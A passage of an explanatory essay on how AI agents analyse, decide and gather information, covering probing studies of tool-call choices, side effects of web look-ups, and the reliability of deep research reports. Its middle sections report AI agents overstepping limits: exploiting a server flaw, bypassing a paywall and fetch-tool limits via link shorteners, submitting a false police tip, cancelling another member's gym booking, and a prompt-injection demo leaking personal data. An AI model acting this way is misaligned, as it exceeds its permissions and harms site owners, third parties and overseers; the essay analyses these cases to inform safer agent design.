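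The jump to .976 does not necessarily mark the moment of decision. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often written its conclusion and is about to state it, and a probe can detect either the written conclusion or the upcoming statement. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined points where it was about to mention a wrong candidate on the way to the right answer. One probe identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases. Another, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations, was correct in 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Anyone who treated the first probe's result as a decision would have concluded that the model had chosen an answer it was about to reject.

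Han and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B. Even before the model had mentioned any option, a probe could read its final answer much more easily than the next option it would mention. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the researchers couldn't tell which change reversed the result.

The simplest version of this objection doesn't apply to the early predictions in the tool-call experiments, because the next token there begins the reasoning rather than a call. It does apply to the near-perfect predictions at the end of reasoning and to the .976 figure. Mendi and Bent's finding that the signal is weak at the start still holds, at least for the short conversations they mainly tested. On full conversations, they found a modest early signal.

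### Recognising a need and acting on it

A single tool call can also be divided into analysis and decision. Estimating how likely the model is to get the answer right without a tool is analysis, and choosing whether to call the tool is a decision, like choosing a search.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when four small models needed a tool with when they called one. The researchers had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. Depending on the model, tool use did not match need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator without needing it in 38.2% of arithmetic problems,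 while the smallest Llama model failed to call it when needed in 39.0%.

Probes could often detect both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one. But at the last point before the model wrote anything, the two probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. In most cases where the model's action didn't match the need, the first probe had identified the need correctly. When the researchers used that probe to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

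Cheng and colleagues call this a knowing–doing gap, but "knowing" may be too strong. The probe learned to separate questions the model fails from questions it gets right, and in arithmetic it could do much of this by detecting long expressions. It worked less well on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues to the difficulty. Unnecessary calls are also easier to excuse than missed ones, and they aren't always mistakes. If a calculator call uses almost no resources, a model loses little by checking a sum it would have got right.

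In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked six models with up to 70 billion parameters to consider whether they needed a tool. If reasoning text were the analysis stage, this should have brought the models' calls into line with their needs. The models dropped some unnecessary calls, but they also dropped necessary ones. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Yet probes predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC of .89 to .96 before the models wrote anything.

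Large commercial models show a similar mismatch in their behaviour. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task required and separately recorded which tools they used. On tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5.5 correctly named none in 68.1% of cases but used none in only 32.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, the figures were 44.7% and 14.5%. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, naming no tool in 24.4% of cases but using none in 46.5%. A model's statement about which tools a task requires therefore doesn't reliably predict which ones it will use.

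### Can reasoning text serve as a separate stage?

The experiments don't show that models always analyse before they decide. On the tool-call benchmarks, the choice was largely predictable before reasoning began. In the grid world it settled about halfway through the reasoning, and in the group conversations it became readable only at the end. Most plausibly, a model relies more on its reasoning when a task takes several steps to work out than when the request almost determines the response. The two versions of the conversation model showed that training matters too.

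In the nightly job, the agent might have compared two repairs and then chosen to convert the dates, or it might have leaned towards editing the program as soon as it saw the error and then written a comparison that favoured that repair. The text could be identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which happened. This also matters to people who rely on an agent's written plan.

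The text is therefore more clearly unreliable as a record of the decision than as information. An employee can open the file to check the claim that 412 rows have the day before the month, whether or not that claim influenced the agent. The employee has to judge for themselves the claim that converting the dates was better than skipping the rows, and can't assume that this was why the agent converted them.

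The transplant experiments are mildly encouraging for the test of inspectable hand-over. Changing the text often changed the action, so a designer can influence the action by controlling the text that precedes it. But the same experiments show that false text can redirect the action just as effectively. And when a model has settled its choice early, a person who reads the analysis before the call is reading it after the decision.

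Most of the evidence about activations comes from open models with 2 to 20 billion parameters, although Sun and colleagues' probes worked at 70 billion. Outsiders can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models in the same way. The study with GPT-5.5 suggests that the mismatch between stated need and action isn't confined to small models, but it doesn't show when a larger model forms its choice. Stronger models may reason more effectively, which could make their choices depend more on the text they write. They may also solve more problems without writing anything, which would make their choices depend less on it.

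The findings about yes-or-no choices carry over to longer work to some extent. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, using pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They took a steering direction from these pairs and applied it in long simulated telecom sessions with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the direction stopped 36.7% of the calls, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns when the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random direction had almost no effect.

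The choice among many tools is harder to steer. With a list of 15 tools, Wu and colleagues could switch the call to a tool they had picked in 56% to 78% of pairs, across eight models. With 150 tools, the rate fell to 20% to 25% on the three models they tested, partly because their method changed only the first token of the tool's name. The method never separated near-synonyms, such as a tool for sending an email and one for sending a message. The choice of a repair is even more open, since the agent in the nightly job could have converted the dates, skipped the rows, asked the shop to resend the file or done something nobody had listed. A probe can only distinguish among answers that a researcher has labelled in advance.

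## Is gathering information harmless when an agent does it?

An agent can change things while gathering information, because it gathers information by making tool calls, and a tool that can read a website can often change it too. In the nightly job, the coding agent read a log, searched a file and ran the program's tests, and all three counted as acquisition. The four-stage model describes acquisition as sensing and registering data, which suggests that it leaves the world as it was and is part of why it seems safe to automate. A radar display fits that description, since one that highlights the wrong aircraft may mislead a controller, but the aircraft keeps flying as before.

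### Effects and purposes

Researchers who study planning often describe an agent that can't see everything with a *partially observable Markov decision process*. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's 1998 paper is a standard treatment. The world is in some state s, and the agent has a belief b(s), the probability it gives to each state, as in the grid-world experiment. Every action a comes with two sets of probabilities:

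- T(s′ | s, a), the *transition*, is the probability that the action moves the world from s to s′.
- O(o | s′, a), the *observation*, is the probability that the agent then observes o.

After acting and observing o, the agent updates its belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum is over every state s the world could have been in, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

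This model has no separate class of sensing actions. Any action may change the world, and any action may tell the agent something. A purely informative action is the special case in which T leaves the state unchanged, so T is 1 when s′ = s and 0 otherwise. The formula then becomes

b′(s) ∝ O(o | s, a) × b(s)

which is Bayes' rule, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence.

Suppose an agent is checking whether a train has a seat left and starts with a probability of 60%. The railway's seat map is right 90% of the time. If the map shows a free seat, the probability rises to (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 93%. Reading the map doesn't affect the seat. The agent could also try to book. A confirmation would prove that a seat was free, so booking is more informative, but it also takes the seat.

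In 1994 the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio drew a related distinction. A *pragmatic* action directly advances the task, while an *epistemic* action uncovers information or makes it easier to use. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies these terms to language-model agents and illustrates them with a Rubik's Cube. Turning one face is pragmatic because it changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube is epistemic because it shows another side without changing the puzzle.

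The two distinctions don't match, because T describes what an action does, while Kirsh and Maglio's terms mostly describe its purpose. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent in a simulated laboratory builds a circuit to test whether an unknown material conducts electricity. The action's purpose is epistemic, but it changes the laboratory by adding a circuit. Liu and colleagues also point out that an action's form doesn't reveal its purpose. A harness can't determine from a website request alone whether the agent is looking something up or getting something done.

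Planning researchers faced this problem well before language-model agents. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) distinguishes what an action reports to the agent from what it changes, and allows a sensing action to do both. Without that distinction, a planner could make something true instead of finding out whether it is true, like someone who books a seat to learn whether one is free. *Learning Action Models* (2015) also lets a single action change both beliefs and facts.

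*E-PDDL* (2021) describes a planning language in which each action has one of three types: world-altering, sensing, or announcement, which affects what others believe. A web search is both sensing for the agent and an announcement to whoever runs the search engine.

Whether a look-up changes the state depends on what the designer includes in the state. Looking at a seat map doesn't change the seat, but if the state also includes the railway's record of who looked, every request changes it. Most of these changes are trivial, so the practical problem is finding the ones that aren't.

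### How a look-up can do harm

A search can reveal what the user is doing. Suppose a company secretly plans to buy a rival, and an analyst asks an agent for background. The agent searches for the rival's debts, its largest shareholders and the rules on takeovers. Anyone who sees these searches together can guess the plan. An analyst searching by hand might have phrased them more vaguely or left one out. Liu and colleagues warn in general terms that additional observations can increase privacy and security exposure.

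Fetching a web page can also send data out, because the agent has to send a request to someone else's computer. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes a demonstration on his own account in which he got Claude to send his name, his employer and the answers to his security questions to an attacker's server. Claude did this with a tool meant only for reading web pages, and nothing in the conversation showed that the data had left. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes a 2025 flaw, since fixed, through which OpenAI's research assistant could leak data from a user's mailbox.

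Forms, logins and bookings change records more directly. Jungco's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system and removed a member from a waitlist. The security company Aikido then built an imitation of the system. Its web page showed only the next seven days, but its server didn't enforce that limit or check whose booking someone was cancelling. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), the model got past the seven-day limit in nine of ten runs, and in two it cancelled another member's confirmed booking. These agents were making bookings, but an agent only checking which sessions had space would have used the same interface, with the same power to cancel.

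Running a program to see what it does is another way of gathering information that can have side effects. Liu and colleagues use the term *probing* for creating a situation and observing the response. In the nightly job, badly configured tests could have written made-up sales into the company's real records. The risk is greater on a computer that belongs to someone else. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. Such commands can delete files or just list them, but even listing them without permission is an intrusion.

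Agents that only read can still burden a website by requesting too many pages. Suppose a small archive's website normally serves 20,000 pages a day. One day, 1,000 people each ask an agent a question about the archive's holdings, and each agent opens 300 pages. The site must serve 300,000 extra pages, 15 times its normal traffic, and the archive pays for the capacity. Without an agent, each person might have given up after opening five pages.

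An agent can weigh the value of a search against such costs only if someone includes them in the calculation. Liu and colleagues note that a single cost figure combines several kinds of cost, and suggest that privacy and safety may work better as fixed limits than as costs to trade off.

It also matters whose work the agent counts. In the nightly job, a search was worth 5 units of work. Suppose it takes 1 unit of work from the employee and creates 20 for the owner of an outside database. An agent that counts only the employee's work would calculate a net gain of 4 units from searching, but the net result for everyone together is a loss of 16.

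### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

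Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. As Rijo notes, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs with such behaviour. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how often an agent behaves this way on an ordinary search.

The cases also differ in whether the model was looking something up at the time. It most clearly was in the cases where Claude accessed restricted data. One of these, which became public later in October, involved vote counts from the state of Georgia. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation to the news site Axios. Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project and, without being asked, requested a token for a dashboard whose information normally costs money. An old version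 of the state agency's website issued such tokens to visitors. Claude retrieved only total vote counts, not individual voters' records.

Accounts of this case conflict. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the episode a training run, so the statistics project may have been an exercise. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026), the office of Georgia's secretary of state said the information was available on its free public data site. If so, the state probably lost no income. The disagreement matters because a harness that has to block unauthorised reading needs a clear answer about what is authorised, and the company and the state didn't agree on one even afterwards.

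The link-shortening cases almost certainly arose during look-ups too, since fetch tools are made for retrieving pages. The server case is harder to classify. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, attributes the incidents to agents told to solve problems by searching for resources online. That would make the server case a look-up as well, but the description is too broad to rely on, because it doesn't fit the best-known incident.

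That incident was the false tip to the police, described in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later, and then found it in the site's records. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. In both cases, the model went too far while filling in a form, not while looking up information.

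The false tip is therefore poor evidence that searching is dangerous. In the cases that clearly or probably began as look-ups, Claude read things it had no permission to read, or got past limits on how it could read them. This is a narrower problem than inventing evidence in a murder case, but it is more relevant to acquisition. It also seems to be part of a general pattern. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls *persistence*: when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Сизов reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information.

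A person who meets a paywall also has to choose whether to pay, give up or look for a way around it. When an agent makes that choice during a search, it is deciding and acting, even though it appears to be only acquiring information.

### Radar had effects too

One could object that none of this is new. Radar, an early example of acquisition in the 2000 paper, sends out pulses, and a military aircraft that detects them can learn where the radar is. X-rays expose patients to radiation, and engineers test the strength of some parts by breaking them. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* already counts side effects as part of the cost of sensing, along with whatever an agent must do to get the sensor working.

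The objection is right that sensing has always had effects, and the four-stage model simplified by grouping all sensing together. But a radar has few effects, such as giving away its position, and its designers know them beforehand. An agent writes each request from whatever is in its context, which may include private files or text that someone planted there, and it often picks the destination as well. Its requests can have a much wider range of effects, such as cancelling a stranger's gym booking, and the designer can't examine them one by one in advance.

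In the older cases, people also treat a measurement as an action when it has serious effects, and they weigh the harm it could do. A doctor needs a reason to order an X-ray, and engineers don't break the only copy of a part to test it. Treating an agent's riskier look-ups the same way would extend an old practice.

When acquisition is fully automated and action is kept manual, a radar display can change almost nothing without a person. An agent with live web access can make changes while gathering information unless the harness prevents it, so a designer who relies on those two settings alone may overlook changes made without a person.

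### What the limits cost

A harness can limit the effects of look-ups in several ways, and each takes away some of what makes an agent useful.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a stored copy of the web | Any contact with live sites | Current prices, live databases and pages nobody has copied |
| List of allowed sites | Contact with sites off the list | Sources nobody thought of in advance |
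| Page requests only | Most submissions and bookings | Databases that need a form or a login |
| A person's approval for each form | Submissions nobody has looked at | Time, and work that runs overnight |

Of these options, a stored copy best protects the outside world, because the agent's reading can't alter a live record or slow down a live site. Even the searches stay private if the copy is on the user's own computer, but if another company provides it, that company still sees them. A stored copy is often almost as good as a live source for a question about history or settled science. It is nearly useless for the train seat, since a seat map from last week is a poor guide to which seats are free tonight.

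A list of allowed sites controls where an agent sends requests but not what those requests do. A careful person might well include the Philadelphia police site, for example, because it is a legitimate source. The list also has to apply to a request's final destination, since a shortened link hides where it leads. A shorter list is safer, but it can exclude sources the user didn't know about, and an agent is often most useful for finding those.

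Restricting the agent to page requests works less well on the web than in theory. By convention, requesting a page shouldn't change anything on the server, but this holds only if the site's programmers follow the convention. Some sites use the same type of request for both searches and changes, so a harness that blocks that type also blocks harmless searches. The gym in Aikido's test had a kind of interface that commonly works this way. Read-only access also doesn't stop data from leaving, as Paul's demonstration showed.

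Requiring approval for forms targets the kind of action that led to the false tip. A person who read that form before Claude submitted it would probably have refused to approve it. The requirement might have made no difference in the Georgia case, because the harness may not classify a token request as a form. A designer could require approval for anything that isn't clearly a page request, but then a search across 40 databases could interrupt the user 40 times.

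Any of these four limits can also make a task impossible, and an agent that doesn't stop when that happens may look for another way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents in cybersecurity tests often try other routes if their target is offline. Claude's use of link shorteners to get around the fetch tool's limit is a small example from ordinary page fetching. The limits are still worth keeping, but the harness has to enforce them itself, and the agent needs clear permission to return without an answer.

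Anthropic recommends stating a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that there is no internet access. If that claim is false, a model may treat real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The instructions had described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

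Checking transcripts afterwards restricts the agent least, but it can't undo anything and it may miss cases. Anthropic's first scan for those incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage picked out. This wider scan found all four incidents and no others as serious.

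Testing organisations have mostly chosen to cut access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that live internet access used to be standard in cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but no longer is. In 9 of 43 test runs at the institute, Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The model was asked to retrieve protected data with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so 9 in 43 isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in everyday research.

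By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had switched off live web access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. According to Rijo, the tools blocked every case in the report. That is a reasonable first test but an easy one, because Anthropic already knew those cases. While access is off, the company can't test how its models handle the live web. Some of the evaluations had allowed access so that Anthropic could grade Claude on real-world tasks.

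For everyday use, a designer can set different limits for different parts of the work. An agent can search a stored copy first and go to the live web only for what it can't find there. The harness can also keep private data away from the part of the work that needs live access, which would reduce leaks more reliably than asking the model to be careful. For example, the agent in the nightly job can find 412 dates in the wrong format without web access, and an agent checking tonight's train doesn't need the sales file.

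## Do deep research assistants stop at analysis?

A deep research assistant is an agent that searches the web, often for many minutes, and returns a report with citations. Apart from any side effects of browsing, it changes nothing outside the report, and the reader decides what to do next. Among current agents, it comes closest to what Parasuraman and colleagues called information automation, which they were willing to accept at a high level.

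### From question to report

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome they need and can add files or limit the search to chosen websites. The assistant may ask clarifying questions, then proposes a research plan that the user can edit. While it works, the user can follow its progress, interrupt it to change the focus, and change which sources it may use. The finished report includes citations or links, a list of sources used, and a history of the research.

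Between the plan and the report, the assistant runs an ordinary agent loop. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the developer documentation for a similar product, describes an agent that searches and reads repeatedly until it writes its output. A typical task might use about 80 searches and cost $1 to $3, and a more thorough version might use up to 160 searches. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is an hour.

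The agent can change what it searches for based on what it reads. If someone asks about heating an old house, the agent might start with the efficiency ratings of heat pumps, read that the ratings come from tests in mild weather, and then search for measurements taken in cold weather.

OpenAI's assistant can read from connected apps such as Google Drive but doesn't use their functions for making changes, so the action stage stays manual. The decision stage has no similar restriction, because a recommendation is just more text in the report. OpenAI intended the product to go beyond analysis from the start. Its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), offered shoppers "hyper-personalized recommendations" on cars, appliances and furniture, and included a sample prompt about which markets a new app should target.

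### What a report leaves out

Parasuraman and colleagues thought a high level of information automation could be a good choice even when it was imperfect, provided people kept access to the raw data and knew how unreliable the system was.

Users can still see all the raw data when a system highlights parts of it, but not when the system filters it. An air traffic controller who distrusts a radar display's highlighting can still look at the whole screen, but may never learn of an aircraft that a filter has hidden.

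A report filters what the agent found. If 80 searches return ten results each and the report cites 30 pages, it leaves out up to 770 results. Most of these are probably duplicates, advertisements or pages about something else, but the reader can't tell which ones the agent was right to leave out. The links lead only to the raw data behind what the report includes, so a reader who wants the rest has to search the activity history or start again.

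Two runs of the same agent can filter sources very differently. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each, with small changes to the prompt. The agent built on an Anthropic model cited 391 different sources, and any two of its reports shared an average of only 5% of their sources. The agent built on an OpenAI model was much more consistent, with 94% of its citations going to the same nine documents, mostly company filings. Different pages often contain the same facts, so the Anthropic-based agent's reports differed less in content than the 5% overlap suggests. Still, someone who reads one report doesn't know what another run would have found.

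The omissions can also lean one way. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave each document i a score Yᵢ between −1, for strong evidence against a claim, and +1, for strong evidence in its favour. The direction of all N available documents is their average:

θ = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ

The agent's analysis covers only the documents it opens. Suppose six of ten studies favour a treatment (+1) and four count against it (−1). The average over all ten, θ, is 0.2, which is weak support. An agent that opens three favourable studies and one unfavourable one gets an average of 0.5, and an agent that opens four favourable ones gets 1. Either agent's report could overstate the support for the treatment even if every citation in it is accurate.

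Xiao and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two open models searched for four rounds each. With the same studies available, listing the supporting ones first instead of the opposing ones shifted the average score of the opened documents by 0.24. A statistical correction reduced the shift to 0.15 by giving more weight to opened documents that the agent had been unlikely to choose and predicting the scores of the unopened ones. The correction requires a known set of documents and a log of the agent's selection probabilities, which readers of commercial reports don't have.

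Four rounds is a very short search. An assistant that runs 80 may see a fairer sample, or it may use them to follow up its first impression. In experiments with short invented documents, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found signs that the order of early evidence affected answers more when agents searched than when they received all the evidence at once. Opening more counter-evidence didn't necessarily make the answers more accurate, so telling an assistant to look for opposing views may help less than hoped.

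### How unreliable are the reports?

To meet the other half of the condition, readers need to know how often reports are wrong. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research products in August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. A language model split each answer into statements and compared them with the text of the sources.

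| Deep research product | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% (40.3% elsewhere in the paper) |

An answer counted as one-sided if it contained no statements for the position in the question or none against it. One sentence from the other side was enough to pass, so these failure rates are high. GPT-5's deep research also gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same debate. A person who asks why something can't work has arguably asked for one side, but a reader who leans one way could easily take such an answer as independent support.

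The other columns deserve more caution. The model's judgements about whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of people who checked 100 cases. Some results also look odd. Gemini's reports averaged 24 statements, of which 12.4% were relevant to the question, so the scripts that copied answers from the websites may have missed much of the text. The products have also changed since the tests.

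Newer audits also find many faulty citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Of the sentences that needed a citation, the share supported by their cited sources was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model. This measure, called citation recall, is stricter than citation accuracy because a sentence with no citation also fails. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, or claims unsupported by anything the agent had read. The rest were mostly missing or incomplete citations, which leave readers unable to check claims that may well be true.

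These systems divide the work among several agents, and Hirsch and colleagues traced where the errors began. In AI-Q, one agent writes notes on several sources at a time and passes them to another agent, which assembles the report. Of the sentences sampled from the notes, 70.8% contained a mistake, compared with 3.8% of the snippets copied from single pages. On a larger set of 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when the second agent received the snippets instead of the notes. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be chance, but it makes sense that an agent, like a controller, would do better with the raw data.

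A working link is weak evidence that a citation supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by biomedical agents and found that only 0.7% were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) couldn't verify 10% to 20% of the claims in financial reports from their citations. One report dated the end of a British investigation of Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November.

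*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from another benchmark, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. Together, the results suggest that between about one in 20 and one in five citations fail in the stronger systems, and many more in the weaker ones. Readers can use these rates to estimate roughly how many citations in a typical report are wrong, but not to identify which ones are wrong in the report they have.

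### Do readers open the sources?

Raw data helps only people who look at it. Sharma and Suchdev cite a study in which participants clicked few of the citations given by answer engines, which return shorter answers than deep research assistants do. This is weak evidence about deep research, because someone who has waited 20 minutes for a report on a serious matter may check more carefully than someone who asked a quick question.

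The length of the reports makes them hard to check, though. In the DeepTRACE audit, GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or about 200 citations per report. At one minute per citation, checking them all would take more than three hours, which would use up much of the time the assistant saved.

Checking a sample is more realistic. If 20% of citations are faulty, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one faulty citation. If 5% are faulty, the chance is 40%. A few minutes of checking can give a reader some idea of how far to trust a report, though it won't reveal sources that the agent left out. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a short user guide, advises users to validate key claims. That is probably the best use of limited time, provided the reader knows which claims their decision depends on.

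### Which of three heat pumps?

Suppose a reader asks an assistant which of three heat pumps to buy, and it finds the following (invented) facts.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, installed | $9,000 | $11,500 | $12,500 |
| Electricity per year | $1,100 | $850 | $800 |
| Total over 5 years | $14,500 | $15,750 | $16,500 |
| Total over 15 years | $25,500 | $24,250 | $24,500 |
| Noise | Loudest | In between | Quietest |

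The assistant could write three different reports from this table. A report that lists all three pumps is at level 2 on the ten-level scale for decisions, because it offers the full set of options. A report that drops A for its high 15-year cost is at level 3, a shortlist. A report that recommends buying B is at level 4. To reach level 5, the assistant would need to be able to place the order once the reader approved.

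Choosing the best pump requires assumptions about the buyer as well as facts about the pumps. A is cheapest for someone who will move in five years, and B is cheapest for someone who will stay for 15. C costs $250 more than B over 15 years, so it is the right choice for anyone who would pay more than that for a quieter machine. Recommending B assumes that the buyer will stay a long time and places little value on quiet, even if the report states neither assumption. These assumptions are part of V, the value of each outcome, which Parasuraman and colleagues treated as the defining feature of a decision.

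Values can also enter the level 2 report. If it gives only the 15-year totals, A looks like a bad buy for everyone. If it leaves out the noise, C looks like a slightly more expensive B. And if the reader hadn't named three pumps, the assistant would have had to pick them from everything on the market, so a table of "all" the options would be a shortlist. EASA counts presenting courses of action as supporting a decision, and that rule fits such a report well.

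Sharma and Suchdev observed this with real agents. Some of their prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth without saying how to judge it, and no agent asked what the user meant. Six of the 12 reports written for these prompts ranked the companies on growth. The four from the OpenAI-based agent considered risk or predictability and put Microsoft ahead, while the two from the Anthropic-based agent went by the pace of growth and put Alphabet ahead. Six rankings on one task are too few to establish how either agent usually behaves, but they show that one word in a prompt can lead to opposite answers. The researchers also used the models directly, without the clarifying questions that OpenAI's product may ask. In the heat pump example, asking how long the reader plans to stay in the house would remove much of the problem.

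Stopping the search is also a decision, and it depends on what the user values, as the choice of a search did in the nightly job. Suppose the assistant could still look for repair records, and there is a 10% chance they would show that B will need a $2,000 repair between its fifth and fifteenth years. For a reader who will stay for 15 years and doesn't mind noise, the search is worth $175, because it has a 10% chance of saving them $1,750 by switching to C. It is worth nothing to a reader who will move in five years, because A is their best choice whatever the records show.

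Google lets the agent decide how much to search within the time limit. Without information about how long the reader will stay, an agent can't judge well whether to continue, and its report may omit that the agent stopped before looking at repairs.

### When the recommendation ignores the evidence

A recommendation can also fail to follow from the evidence in the same report. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave language models documents, some of them misleading, over several turns of a conversation about matters such as health and finance. They asked each model first to reconcile the conflicting evidence and then to make a recommendation.

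Models that acknowledged the conflict more often didn't give safer advice. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged it in 51% of cases and gave recommendations rated dangerous in 67%, while Mistral-7B acknowledged it in 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. Telling a 32-billion-parameter model that it could express uncertainty raised its acknowledgement rate from 43% to 92%, but its rate of dangerous recommendations fell only from 94% to 87%.

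The percentages are unreliable. The small language model that rated the danger greatly overestimated it and hardly agreed with human raters. The test for acknowledgement counted keywords, and "however" alone triggered about half of the hits. People who labelled a smaller sample confirmed the main pattern, that models often mention a conflict and then give dangerous advice anyway. But the main experiments used small, fairly old models with planted documents, not deep research assistants, so they show one way reports can fail, but not how often this happens.

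A report on the heat pumps might note that two tests disagree about B's performance in the cold, then recommend B as though they agreed. A reader who sees the disagreement mentioned may reasonably assume the recommendation took it into account. It is safer to ask what the recommendation would be if the test with the worse result were right.

### Product, prompt or reader

The product keeps the assistant from acting. The harness has no tool for buying a heat pump, so no prompt can make the assistant buy one. This also limits the harm from text planted in a file, which might make the assistant strongly recommend B but couldn't make it place an order.

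The prompt has more influence over whether the assistant stops at analysis. Sharma and Suchdev asked for a comparison, not a choice, and only six of the 36 reports named an overall winner. A user who asks "which should I buy?" will probably get a decision. As with a coding agent, a user can also ask for the facts without a recommendation, and in that sense the stages can be set independently. The harness prevents purchases by not providing a purchasing tool, but it doesn't enforce a request for facts alone, and it can't easily detect that "B suits most homes" is advice.

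How much of the decision readers make themselves depends on how they use the report. Someone who gets a recommendation for B, notices that it assumes 15 years, and buys A because they are moving soon has made their own decision, even with a level 4 report. But a reader can also get the neutral table, order whatever has the lowest number in the last row, and hardly decide anything. In the older air-defence experiment, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information, which is a reason to prefer the table. The difference may be smaller for a heat pump buyer, who has weeks to think.

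A designer can make it easier for readers to decide for themselves. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that interfaces show the criteria behind a comparison and let users change them. If the reader could change 15 years to 5 and see A move to the top, the assistant would still do the analysis, and the reader would supply the values.

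## Do separate planners and executors bring the boundaries back?

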